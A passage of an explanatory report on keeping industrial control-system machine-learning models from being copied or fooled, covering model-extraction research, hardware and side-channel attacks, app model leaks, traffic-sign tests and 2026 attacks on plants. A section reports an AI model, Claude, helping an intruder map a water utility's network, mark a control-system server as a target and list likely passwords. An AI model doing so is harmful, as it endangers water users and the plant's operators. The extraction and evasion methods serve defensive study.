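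The attacker doesn't know the factor of 2 but doesn't need to, since the next layer can offset a different scale in this one. They do need to work out on which side of the fold the neuron is active, which researchers call sign recovery. They can then calculate the bias from the position of the fold. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and repeat the process on the second layer.

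Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) developed this method in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. It now takes modest effort on small networks whose outputs the attacker can see in full. In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) report attacks on unprotected networks with 784 inputs. Copying a network with two hidden layers of 8 neurons took 14 minutes and about 655,000 queries, while copying one with two hidden layers of 128 neurons took up to four hours and about 12 million queries.

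### Copying from labels alone

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adding noise, detecting the attack or returning only labels would each easily break their method. Later attacks have overcome two of these three defences.

An attacker measures a slope by comparing the outputs for two nearby inputs, and rounding the outputs can hide the small difference between them. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested this in a 2026 project report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the summary in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), rounding disrupted the original attack, but an adapted attack recovered the models by using inputs further apart. Moving the inputs apart increases the difference between their outputs without increasing the rounding error.

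*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) found the same for part of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. With outputs rounded to four decimal places, the attack scored only 0.33 for recovering the directions of the weights. When the attacker increased the distance between inputs from 0.01 to 0.30, the score rose to 0.92. Random noise of a similar size gave much the same result.

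Returning only labels makes copying a model much harder, but no longer prevents it. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found that a single neuron that stays on can stop a label-only attack. Finding an input that turns the neuron off gets exponentially harder as networks get deeper, so they proposed recovering its weights from the next layer instead.

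Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) then carried out the whole attack on trained networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The networks had 784 inputs, 10 outputs and either four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never on. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs.

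Copying the smaller networks took about 5.3 billion queries each, and copying the larger ones took about 106 billion. With full outputs, Kurian and Aysu report about 5.7 million queries for a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. The networks aren't identical, but hiding the scores seems to multiply the number of queries needed for an exact copy by a thousand or more. Coarser outputs therefore do more to prevent copying than to prevent an attacker from finding one misleading input.

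Label-only copying is still getting faster. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, cut the attack's computing time by several orders of magnitude and applied it to LeNet-5, a small image network. Ito and colleagues, however, used nearly all of their queries to collect data, and they consider this the next thing to reduce.

### A defence that lasted about a year

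In November 2025, North Carolina State University announced what it called the first defence against these attacks. Kurian said in the NC State (2025) announcement that "we know this mechanism works". (An earlier design by Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, adds extra layers that barely change the predictions but complicate copying.)

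Kurian and Aysu trained the network with a penalty for differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer. If two neurons have nearly the same weights, they should switch at nearly the same inputs. The attacker would then measure the sum of their effects and be unable to separate them. The penalty changed accuracy by less than one percentage point and doesn't slow the model down in use. The standard attack didn't succeed on any protected network within the 48-hour limit. Kurian and Aysu recommended protecting only the first layer, because an attacker who gets that layer wrong can't work out the next one. They acknowledged that the method makes copying harder in practice but doesn't change its theoretical difficulty.

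Wu and colleagues broke the defence in November 2026. They found that similar neurons rarely switch together within the tiny steps an attacker uses. At the three smallest step sizes they tried, none of about 1.6 million probes of six protected networks made two first-layer neurons switch together. The attacker's measurements were therefore still good. The standard attack had failed at the next stage, when it sorted the measurements by neuron. It treated two measurements as coming from the same neuron if about 10 of their 784 weights agreed, and different neurons in a protected network often agree on that many.

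Wu and colleagues instead compared all the weights and the bias. The share of first-layer neurons they recovered rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with errors of at most about one part in five million. They stopped after the first layer, but the recommended version of the defence leaves the other layers unprotected.

This defence had looked strong because the attack used to test it was weak, as was the case with the defences that Uesato and colleagues broke. The attack's failure over 48 hours showed only that one program didn't work. An operator considering such a defence should ask whether anyone who knew how it worked had tried to adapt the attack to it.

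These experiments all aim for a near-perfect copy, which an attacker seldom needs. A rough surrogate can be good enough, as the earlier example of a linear detector showed, and it can take far fewer queries than the billions needed for an exact copy. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, note that attackers have rebuilt object-detection and path-planning models for self-driving vehicles without seeing inside them. They also warn that protecting a model without making it less useful is especially hard where both security and accuracy matter.

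### Models that start from public weights

Some plant models are partly exposed before an attacker sends any query. For example, an engineer who wants a camera system to spot leaks may download a public image network and fine-tune it, which means training it further on pictures of the site. Fine-tuning often changes the published weights only a little, so anyone who downloads the same network has a surrogate that may be close to the hidden model.

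The model is most exposed when the engineer trains only the last layer and freezes the rest, because the attacker then has an exact copy of every layer before the last. If the attacker alters a picture of a leak until the frozen layers produce the same output as they do for a picture of a dry pipe, the last layer gets the same input for both and must give the same result, whatever its secret weights are. The attacker may not achieve a perfect match, but hiding the last layer does nothing to prevent one.

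The water detectors are less exposed in this way because engineers trained those autoencoders from scratch on the plant's own readings. Changing many of a public network's weights during fine-tuning would also make the public version a worse surrogate, though this takes more data and training time. Keeping the public network's name secret helps only if an attacker can't guess it or try several networks.

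### Hardening a secret model against public ones

Sitawarin and colleagues designed a defence, PubDef, that protects only against transfer attacks calculated using public models. They assume that the weights stay secret and that other measures stop query attacks.

The work on PubDef first treated defence as a game in which the defender trains four models, each against attacks from a different public model, and picks among them at random. With the best probabilities for picking each model, accuracy under attack was 73%. A single model trained against all four attacks was more than 90% accurate against each. PubDef therefore trains one model against attacks from a few public models that were trained in different ways.

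The researchers tested it with 264 attacks, each pairing one of 24 public models with one of 11 methods. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under the most successful of these attacks. CIFAR-100 is a set of small images in 100 classes.

| Images | Ordinary model: no attack / attack | Adversarial training: no attack / attack | PubDef: no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
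| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef kept most of the ordinary model's accuracy and was more accurate under attack than adversarially trained models. It had trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks, so it also protected against many attacks it hadn't seen. Half of the public models were hardened, and Fenaux and colleagues later found that hardened models are the more dangerous surrogates when the target is also hardened.

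The protection depends on secrecy, however. A white-box attack reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, the Square attack reduced it to 8.8% with 1,000 queries. Adding noise to the inputs raised accuracy under that attack to 75.6%, but lowered accuracy without an attack by 3.5 points.

Sitawarin and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't train a model, though they accept that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and perhaps get past the defence. The black-box attacker on C-Town did train a network, using recorded readings, so PubDef's results are weak evidence of how well it would stop that kind of intruder. PubDef's designers tested it only on images, and no one else appears to have published a test of it. It may suit a plant's camera system if the operator is confident the weights won't leak.

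### A control network with no query interface

If a control network is isolated and its models accept no outside queries, an outsider can't use a model's outputs to find misleading inputs or copy the model. Models on the business network or in a vendor's online service lack this protection.

An intruder who has broken into the isolated network can still send false readings, but using them to copy the model exactly is close to impossible. At one query a second, the label-only attack on the four-layer neural network would take about 170 years. Copying even the smallest neural network that gave full outputs would take more than a week of constant false readings. Both attacks also assume that the attacker can set every input to any value, whereas an intruder may control only a few sensors. A short query attack is possible, but it would set off alarms.

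Isolation makes recordings harder to get, but an intruder who has them can still use them to build attacks like those on the water systems and the power grid, because these attacks need no queries. Restricting who can see the detector's scores would hinder the distillation attack on the grid, but not the attacks on the water systems, which used only the plant's readings.

If the same model is sold in a mass-market device, an attacker can also buy one and query it at home, where its alarms alert nobody. At 1,000 queries a second, 12 million queries take less than four hours and 5.3 billion take about two months. The published attacks need high-precision arithmetic, so they might fail on a device that stores its weights as 8-bit numbers. However, the buyer could also try to read the weights from the chip's power use or emissions.

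## Tests of protections for stored and running models

An attacker who can copy a model's file, or read the memory of the machine that runs it, doesn't need queries or a surrogate model. Operators can restrict access to the file, encrypt it, disguise its contents, or run the model in a protected part of the processor. Researchers have defeated the disguises and the processor protections in tests, often with physical access to the machine. These measures therefore protect a model in a locked control centre better than one in a roadside cabinet.

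### Restricting who can reach the weights

*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, lists ways to protect the weights of deployed models. One is role-based permission, under which a maintenance engineer might be able to install a detector and read its alarms, while only the people who retrain it can open the weights. Another is to store weights on secure servers instead of on local devices. That suits a model at the control centre, but a controller that must keep working when its network link fails needs its own copy of the weights.

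RAND's full list also includes badges and guards for the places that hold weights, separate network segments for the systems that process them, and regular backups, though each backup is another copy to protect. RAND matches every control to the threats it should reduce but gives no test results, so the case for access control is based on general experience with computer security.

Operators can also encrypt each site's model with its own key, so that a stolen key opens only one model. A log of who opened the file can show the utility that the weights may have leaked, though it can't prevent copying. A two-person rule requires a colleague's approval for every export, which stops a dishonest engineer from exporting a model alone but can delay an urgent repair at night.

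A one-way gateway lets data leave the control network but not enter it, so an intruder in the utility's office network can't log in to the controller and copy its model. The intruder can still read whatever the gateway sends out. If that includes the plant's sensor readings, the intruder has the same kind of data that the black-box attacker on C-Town used, and that attacker did about as well as one who knew the weights.

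Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that ordinary break-ins are often a more practical way to attack a system's AI than adversarial inputs, provided the attacker can get access. An intruder who can write to the model file can change the weights. RAND's list therefore includes hashes and digital signatures, which let a controller reject an altered file even if the weights are public.

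### Encryption and where to keep the key

Encrypting weights at rest (in storage) protects them from someone who steals a disk or a backup without the key. The protection ends when the model starts, because the software has to decrypt the weights into memory before the processor can multiply the readings by them to calculate an output. Anyone with full control of the machine can then read the weights from memory.

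In a control centre, an administrator can enter the model's decryption key at startup. A controller in an unattended substation has to restart after a power cut with nobody there to enter the key. If the key is stored on the controller, a thief who steals the controller also gets the key. If the controller fetches the key from the control centre instead, the utility can refuse to send it to a stolen device. But then the controller can't load its model while the link is down, and a storm can cut the power and the link at the same time.

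As a compromise, a security chip can hold the key and release it only if the controller has started with approved software. Someone who removes only the disk can't decrypt the model, but a thief who takes the whole device can switch it on, let it decrypt the model as usual, and attack it while it runs.

### Disguising the model

Obfuscation makes a model hard for people and their tools to analyse, though a computer can still run it. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) applied it to models in TensorFlow Lite, a format for phones and other small devices. Files in this format already lack the functions that calculate gradients. This is a weak form of gradient masking, because an attacker can convert the file to another format and calculate the gradients there.

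The ModelObfuscator tool makes five changes:

- it replaces the names of layers with random letters, so that "Conv2D" might become "Tozwyu";
- it moves the weights out of the model file and into the compiled software that runs the model;
- it records false sizes for the layers' outputs;
- it adds connections that the software ignores;
- it adds layers that have no effect on the result.

Zhou and colleagues tested the tool on ten models, and the models' outputs didn't change. Average running time rose by about 1%, from 108.8 to 110.2 seconds per 1,000 inputs, and peak memory use by 20%, from 62.2 to 74.8 MB. The 183 MB software library grew by between 9 and 126 MB. Five extraction tools, each of which had worked on at least eight of the unprotected models, failed on all ten protected ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that a person could still recover a model by reverse-engineering the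 compiled library, though this would take a lot of manual work.

The following year, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) automated this in *DynaMO*. Their tool runs the model instead of analysing the disguised file, and copies each layer's weights when the library loads them for a calculation. On the same ten models, it recovered an average of 98.8% of the weights and almost always distinguished real layers from false ones, taking between 5 and 20 minutes per model. Like encryption at rest, the disguise fails because the correct weights have to appear in memory when the model runs.

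Zhou and colleagues then proposed disguising a model's weights so that it can run without ever restoring the originals. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies the result by 2. If the developer doubles the first weight and halves the second, they become 6 and 1, and the output is still six times the input. Anyone who reads the memory finds only the disguised weights. The method adds very little running time, whereas full cryptographic protection is usually too demanding for small devices.

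Adding false layers to a network may stop a competitor from learning the original weights, but it gives little protection against adversarial attack. The altered network gives the same output as the original for every input, so its gradients are also the same. An attacker who copies the altered network can use it, without removing the false layers, to calculate the same misleading inputs as the original would give.

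Disguises also make a model harder for its buyer to check. Model files can carry malicious code, and Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models turned up on Hugging Face, a public repository, in early 2024. They advise organisations to scan models and test them in isolation before using them. A utility that accepts a disguised model with a custom library puts code it can't easily inspect on its control network.

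### Protected areas of a processor

Chip makers designed trusted execution environments (TEEs) to hide code and data even while a program runs. The processor encrypts the program's memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so an administrator who controls the operating system sees only encrypted data. In a process called attestation, the chip also uses its unique key to sign a report of the software it has loaded. A vendor's server can check this report and withhold the model's decryption key unless the protection is on. Because TEEs can hide a model from the people who run the machine, researchers have also proposed them for audits.

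If the protected memory is small, a developer can put only some of a model's layers in it. If those are the last layers, an attacker can read the earlier ones and use them to craft misleading inputs, just as they could with the public layers of a fine-tuned model. Intel's older protected areas on PC chips supported up to 512 MB, more than enough to hold an entire detector that reads a few dozen sensors.

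In 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that someone with physical access could get past the TEEs on current server processors (*TEE.fail*, 2026). They placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted traffic. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could work out secrets by matching repeated patterns to known values, without breaking the cipher.

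Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. They also had to modify the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the module they monitored. The attack therefore requires control of both the hardware and the software, which a dishonest owner has but a passer-by doesn't.

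Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys, though not a model's weights, from Intel machines whose security status was fully up to date. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report that the protection is on, and a vendor's server that accepts the report would then send the key that decrypts the model. Chuang and colleagues also ran unprotected programs that passed Nvidia's check for protected graphics processors, and extracted signing keys from a protected area on a recent AMD chip.

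The chip makers regard this as the owner's responsibility. Intel's notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that the company's protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position, according to Chuang and colleagues. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that both companies had issued advisories. Intel told the researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption by updating the processor's internal code.

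New hardware may not solve the problem soon. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that Intel's older PC version resisted such attacks because it varied the encryption with each write to memory, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. The paper calls waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic and notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better. Some services now check that a protected machine is in a known secure location before sending it secrets. A utility could do the same for models in its control centre, but an unattended substation would fail that check.

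Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the secret seed from which each chip derives its attestation key.

All these results concern server processors. Small controllers usually have different chips, often with simpler protected areas, so neither the successful attacks nor the vendors' security claims apply directly to them.

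### Reading a chip from the outside

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Researchers can record these signals over many runs and use statistics to find the weights that best explain them. The attack works even if the stored model is encrypted, because the chip still has to calculate with the real weights.

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used a laboratory oscilloscope and a fine electromagnetic probe to recover weights from two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras, drones and vehicles. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) used similar equipment, with a motorised table to position the probe, on Google's Edge TPU, a chip built to run neural networks on small devices. It recovered the models' architecture but not their weights.

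| Study | Device | What the researchers recovered | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters from the first two layers | 11–12 days to record and align the signals, then about 6 minutes per weight | Heatsink removed, architecture known, an identical device to practise on |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 parameters from the first layer | 2 days to record and align the signals, then about 5 minutes per weight | The same, plus control over the inputs |
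| Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | Architecture, with 99.91% accuracy | About 3 hours per layer | Fan and heatsink removed, ability to run other models on the device |

Knowing only a model's architecture is of limited use to someone attacking a plant, since hiding it gave little protection in the water experiments. However, an attacker needs to know the architecture before trying to recover the weights.

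At 5 minutes per weight, recovering the 5,000 weights of a detector would take about 17 days of computing on one machine, and less on several. This assumes that every layer is as easy to read as the first, which is doubtful. On the Orin Nano, each signal from the deeper layers depends on four weights, which raises the number of combinations to try from 256 to more than 4 billion. The network that Horvath and colleagues attacked also had random weights, not trained ones.

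Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on BarraCUDA, simulated such an attack in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*. They assumed the attacker could measure the signals without any noise, and examined how many recordings it would take to copy a whole trained network.

Recovering a standard encryption key took fewer than ten recordings. Making an approximate copy of a simple eight-layer network, as accurate as the original, took 5,000 recordings, and copying an 11-layer network in the same way took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 weren't enough. The number of layers mattered much more than the number of weights. With a realistic amount of noise, recovering even the first layer took more than ten million recordings.

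Qaiss and colleagues found two reasons why networks are harder to read than keys. A network discards detail as it processes an input, so signals from the deeper layers vary less and reveal less. Rounding also hides small differences. In the 16-bit format that many devices use, numbers just above 8 are about 0.008 apart, so adding either 0.002 or 0.003 to 8 leaves 8. An attacker can't tell from the rounded sum which of two weights produced it.

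However, an attacker seldom needs to know which weight is correct, because two weights that give the same sum work equally well in a surrogate. Approximate copies also took far fewer recordings than exact ones. Recovering a complete network exactly under realistic conditions remains an unsolved problem. Many plant models have only a few layers, so they may be easier to copy than the large image networks in these tests.

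The attacks are also improving. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialised units that newer Nvidia chips use for most neural-network calculations. In an exploratory test, they also detected emissions from a desktop graphics card running a language model, through glass and from 100 cm away. They note that if a developer has fine-tuned a public model by changing only a small share of its weights, an attacker needs to extract only the changed weights.

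Designers can shield the chip, add noise, randomise the order of the multiplications, or mask the numbers with random values. Masking slows the calculation, which may rule it out in systems with strict time limits. Nvidia acknowledged the findings about its Jetson boards and advised customers to prevent physical access.

### Constraints in a plant

Intel, AMD and Nvidia all leave physical security to the machine's owner. That security is hardest to provide at the sites where controllers are installed. A water utility, for example, may have hundreds of small, unstaffed sites with a fence and a padlock.

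Time limits rule out some measures. A detector that takes a reading every 15 minutes, like the one on C-Town, has ample time to decrypt its model or run it in a protected area. A protective relay may have to disconnect a line within a few hundredths of a second, so its engineers need to know the longest possible delay as well as the average.

Old equipment often has no security chip or TEE, and a utility won't normally replace a working controller just to hide a model. Controllers also stay in service for around 20 years, which gives attackers time to defeat these defences. The published tool for undoing ModelObfuscator's disguise appeared about 15 months after the disguise itself. A controller bought in 2025 with a memory encryption flaw that no update can fix might still be in use in 2045.

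Vendors usually need access for maintenance. A remote connection for the vendor can bypass a one-way gateway, and an intruder who steals the vendor's password can use the same connection. If only the vendor holds the key to the model, the utility may be unable to restore the controller after the vendor goes out of business. The utility can hold the key as well, but that creates another copy to guard.

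### One controller and three attackers

Suppose an anomaly detector runs on a small computer in an unattended pumping station. The utility keeps a master copy of the model at its control centre, and the vendor maintains the detector remotely. One attacker has broken into the utility's office network, another is an engineer who works on the model, and a third steals the computer from its cabinet. The table compares how well each measure would keep them from getting the weights.

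| Measure | Remote intruder | Insider | Thief of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based permissions, two-person rule and one-way gateway | Strong, unless the intruder uses the vendor's connection | Stops one person exporting the model alone, if the rule covers every copy | None |
| Encryption at rest | Protects copied files and backups, but not a running model on a machine the intruder controls | None against someone who has the key | Protects a removed disk, but does little if the device can start without outside help |
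| Obfuscation | A short delay once they have copied the model and its software | None if they can open the original | A short delay |
| Trusted execution environment | Good, unless the chip has a flaw that software can exploit | Hides the running copy but not the master copy | Uncertain: physical attacks have defeated server chips |
| Shielding, noise and masking | None | None | Makes recording the chip's emissions slower |

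The remote intruder is the easiest to stop, mainly with ordinary access control. No measure in the table reliably stops the thief, but theft is easy to notice because the control centre would lose contact with the station, and the utility could send someone to check it. The thief would then need a way to falsify readings at the same station after the station had a new controller in order to use the weights. The stolen weights might be useful even if the utility had retrained the detector.

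An attacker who can spend days at the station unnoticed doesn't need the weights, because they can tamper with the sensors or pumps directly. A lock and a cabinet alarm would therefore protect the station better than masking the chip's calculations. None of the measures in the table hides the detector's outputs, so limiting queries is a separate task.

A theft does more damage if other stations use the same weights, because the thief can also prepare attacks on stations where nothing was stolen. Training a separate detector for each station would reduce that risk.

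## Measurements, incidents and surveys from systems in use

Models in systems in use often leak, but attacks on plants have so far succeeded without them. The evidence comes from researchers' tests of products on sale, incidents in which someone got into or past a particular system, and surveys of practitioners about their own models.

### Measurements: copying models from phone apps

An app that runs a model on the phone has to include the weights, so anyone who installs the app has a copy. Anyone who buys a controller with a built-in model also has a copy. For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from one US and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained a model. In 602 of these (41%), the model wasn't encrypted, and anyone could copy it just by unpacking the app. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared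 with 66% on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

Encryption often failed too. Sun and colleagues picked 82 apps that seemed to have encrypted models and got the model to run in 29 of them. In 18 of those 29 (62%), they copied the decrypted model from the phone's memory. Most of these apps had left it there until they released the memory. The 62% cannot be generalised to all encrypted apps, because the researchers chose many of the 82 for their popularity and could not register for some banking apps.

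Vendors often license one model to many customers, so the 18 copied models put 347 apps at risk. One model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, was in 81 apps.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 vendors, and five replied. One had not known its models could leak, and another had not realised what harm a leak could do. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and the fifth, whose encrypted models had leaked anyway, began work on stronger protection. Sun and colleagues argued that leaked models would help criminals get past the face checks in loan apps, but did not test this.

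The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) cites a later study that searched more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models.

### Measurements: from a copied model to a working attack

Having the weights was often not enough to attack a model. *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) searched 62,583 apps and obtained 245 distinct models, of which 177 were unprotected, 60 were encrypted, and 8 used a private format that could be run only inside the app. Standard attack programs worked directly on only 16 of the 245.

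The programs failed on most of the others because an attacker needs more than the model file. The attacker must also know what size of image the model takes, how the app scales the pixel values, and what each output stands for. Deng and colleagues built a tool that works this out from the app's code. Using this tool, and surrogates for the models in private formats, they successfully attacked 116 models. The other 129 were not necessarily resistant, because the study concentrated on image models, which made up about 70% of the total.

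Input scaling is one of the operational parameters, and in these apps hiding it delayed attackers more than hiding the weights did. The same could happen in a plant. An intruder who steals a detector's weights, but not the list showing which sensor feeds each input and in what units, can't yet calculate anything useful. However, if the intruder can also copy the software that prepares the readings, the missing list only delays the attack.

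Other researchers worked without the hidden weights and looked for a public model similar to the one in the app. *SoK*, a review by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes such an attack on apps whose developers had fine-tuned a public model. *Robustness of on device models* reports an earlier, smaller test.

| What the attacker used | Sample | Successfully attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Copied models and standard attack programs | 245 models | 16 (6.5%) |
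| The same, with input formats and output labels worked out | 245 models | 116 (47.3%) |
| Similar public models | 53 apps | 38 (72%) |
| Similar public models | 10 apps | 10 (100%) |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the last two cover only apps that the researchers had chosen as suitable targets. The results do confirm outside the laboratory that a fine-tuned model is partly exposed from the start. Huang and colleagues also describe an attack on iPhone apps that used the models from their Android versions as surrogates. A vendor gains little by hiding a model well in one product if it ships nearly the same model, badly protected, in another.

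As in a plant, an attacker with a perfect copy of the model still needs a way to alter its inputs. Huang and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that an attacker can do this on a phone, because the owner normally decides what the camera sees. The assumption is more plausible for cars, because anyone can put a sticker on a road sign.

### Measurements: what a car owner can extract

In December 2023, three researchers from the Technical University of Berlin showed how to break into the computer that runs Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. Using tools that cost about €600, they briefly lowered the voltage to the processor at the right moment during start-up, which made it skip a security check. This gave them full control of the computer and let them copy its code, its cryptographic keys and stored user data, including a video that the previous owner had deleted.

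Anyone with full control of the computer can also get at its neural networks, so secrecy did not protect them from an owner with time, skill and soldering tools. The researchers did not go on to calculate misleading road signs or markings. They presented their work partly as a way to help crash investigators, who need recordings from the car but are blocked by the same protections.

### Measurements: sign attacks on production cars

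Researchers have published several ways to make a traffic sign unreadable to a car by adding printed patches. They usually calculate the patch on a public model and report how often it also misleads other research models. Little was known about whether such patches work on commercial cars, whose models are secret, although *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported that altered speed-limit signs, made without access to the model, consistently fooled one commercial system.

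Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran a wider range of tests on four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars' recognition systems. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and surrogate model tested. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models.

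Wang and colleagues first repeated three of the attacks on the original research models. The success rates were 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, close to the published figures or better, so poor reproduction of the attacks doesn't explain the difference.

An attack did, however, work every time against certain functions of certain cars. In one such case, the original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%. Results on research models could therefore overstate or understate how well an attack would work on these cars, and keeping the model secret gave some of them no protection.

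Wang and colleagues think a major reason for the failures may be how the cars remember signs. Once a car has recognised a sign, it stores the type and position until it has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it. Suppose a patch works 90% of the time and the car has 20 independent chances to read the sign. The patch hides the sign throughout with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. (Successive camera frames are not really independent, so the true figure would be higher.)

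This memory also works against attackers who know everything about the model. When Wang and colleagues took it into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported level of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. They did not have the cars' weights, so nobody knows how well a white-box attack on these four models would have worked. The road tests can't show how much of the protection came from secrecy. The memory could account for most of it, and a manufacturer can disclose that feature without losing its benefit.

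The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one detection is enough. If the car had 20 independent chances to recognise a fake sign, with a 10% probability each time, it would recognise the sign at least once in 88% of attempts.

Plants have something similar in latching alarms, which stay on until an operator acknowledges them. To avoid setting one off, an intruder has to stay below the threshold at every time step. The black-box and white-box attackers on C-Town still set off the detector at some time steps, so they would have triggered a latching alarm. The drawback is that every false alarm also stays on.

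### Incidents: a virus scanner and an email filter

Two security products show the risk of exposing a deployed model's scores. In both cases, researchers rather than criminals got past the model, and they published their work.

In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way past Cylance's virus scanner, which used a learned model to score files. Its researchers took apart their own copy of the product and turned on detailed logging, which showed how the model arrived at each score. The model was strongly biased towards files resembling a certain video game. The researchers added strings of text from the game to the end of malicious programs, which still ran as before. All ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 got past the model, as did nearly 90% of a larger set of 384.

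BlackBerry Cylance, the vendor, disputed that this was a universal bypass and said it affected only one part of the product. Within days it changed the scoring on its servers and promised an update for customers' machines. It removed the features easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering.

The second case, also from 2019, involved Proofpoint's email filter, which wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed. Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected these scores, trained a surrogate model on them, and used it to find which words improved a message's score. They could then write emails that the real filter rated as harmless, without needing its weights. The public vulnerability record, CVE-2019-20634, lists versions up to 8 September 2019 as affected but describes no fix.

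Neither product is a control system, and a plant is easier to defend in several ways. A virus scanner and an email filter must accept whatever strangers send them, and a failed attempt has almost no consequences for the sender. An attacker can also add any text to a file, whereas false sensor readings have to agree with each other and with the true ones.

The danger of visible scores does carry over to control systems. The distillation attack on the power grid used a detector's past outputs much as Pearce and Landers used the scores in email headers.

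The Cylance case also shows a drawback of secrecy. The model's bias towards a video game was a fault that the vendor had missed. Outsiders found it by examining the model's internals, and the vendor repaired it only after they had published their findings. If the internals had been better hidden, the bypass would have been harder to find, but the fault would probably have stayed in the product for longer.

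### Incidents: attacks on plants in 2026

In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned of attackers targeting Siemens S7 controllers in water, energy, food, chemical and manufacturing plants. According to their *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers used internet scanning services to find controllers exposed to the internet, then got in through known software flaws and default or missing passwords. They then ran scripts, written with the help of AI and disguised as monitoring tools, that could read and write a controller's memory, settings and program.

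The agencies believe the attackers were mainly exploring and preparing for later disruption. The advisory mentions no attack on an AI model, but it supports the case for restricting who can read a plant's settings, because the attackers used what they read to learn how each plant worked.

The agencies' advice focuses more on restricting access in general than on secrecy. They tell operators to list their controllers, install updates, disconnect the controllers from the internet, strengthen passwords and watch for unusual traffic. Two of the recommended measures specifically limit reading: a setting that blocks both reading and writing, and Siemens's "know-how protection", which locks parts of a controller's program with a password.

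*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an earlier intrusion in which AI picked out the industrial target. In January 2026 an attacker broke into the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos analysed more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them scripts written by AI. The attacker had asked Anthropic's model Claude to explore the network and had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude identified a server that linked the office to the plant's control systems, classified it as an important target, read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled lists of likely passwords. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control network.

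Other attackers did cause damage. A US alert in spring 2026 blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers for downtime and financial losses at American sites (Tom's Hardware, *US cybersecurity agency issues an urgent alert*). Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) adds that in early August, suspected Iranian state-backed hackers were reported to have targeted water systems in several US states.

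| Incident | Way in | What followed | Attack on an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility in Monterrey, January 2026 | Office network, then password guessing | No sign that the attacker reached the control network | None reported |
| Iranian-affiliated attacks on US controllers, 2026 | Controllers exposed to the internet | Copied and altered control programs, downtime, financial losses | None reported |
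| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Exposed controllers, known flaws, weak passwords | Reading and writing of controller memory, probably as preparation | None reported |

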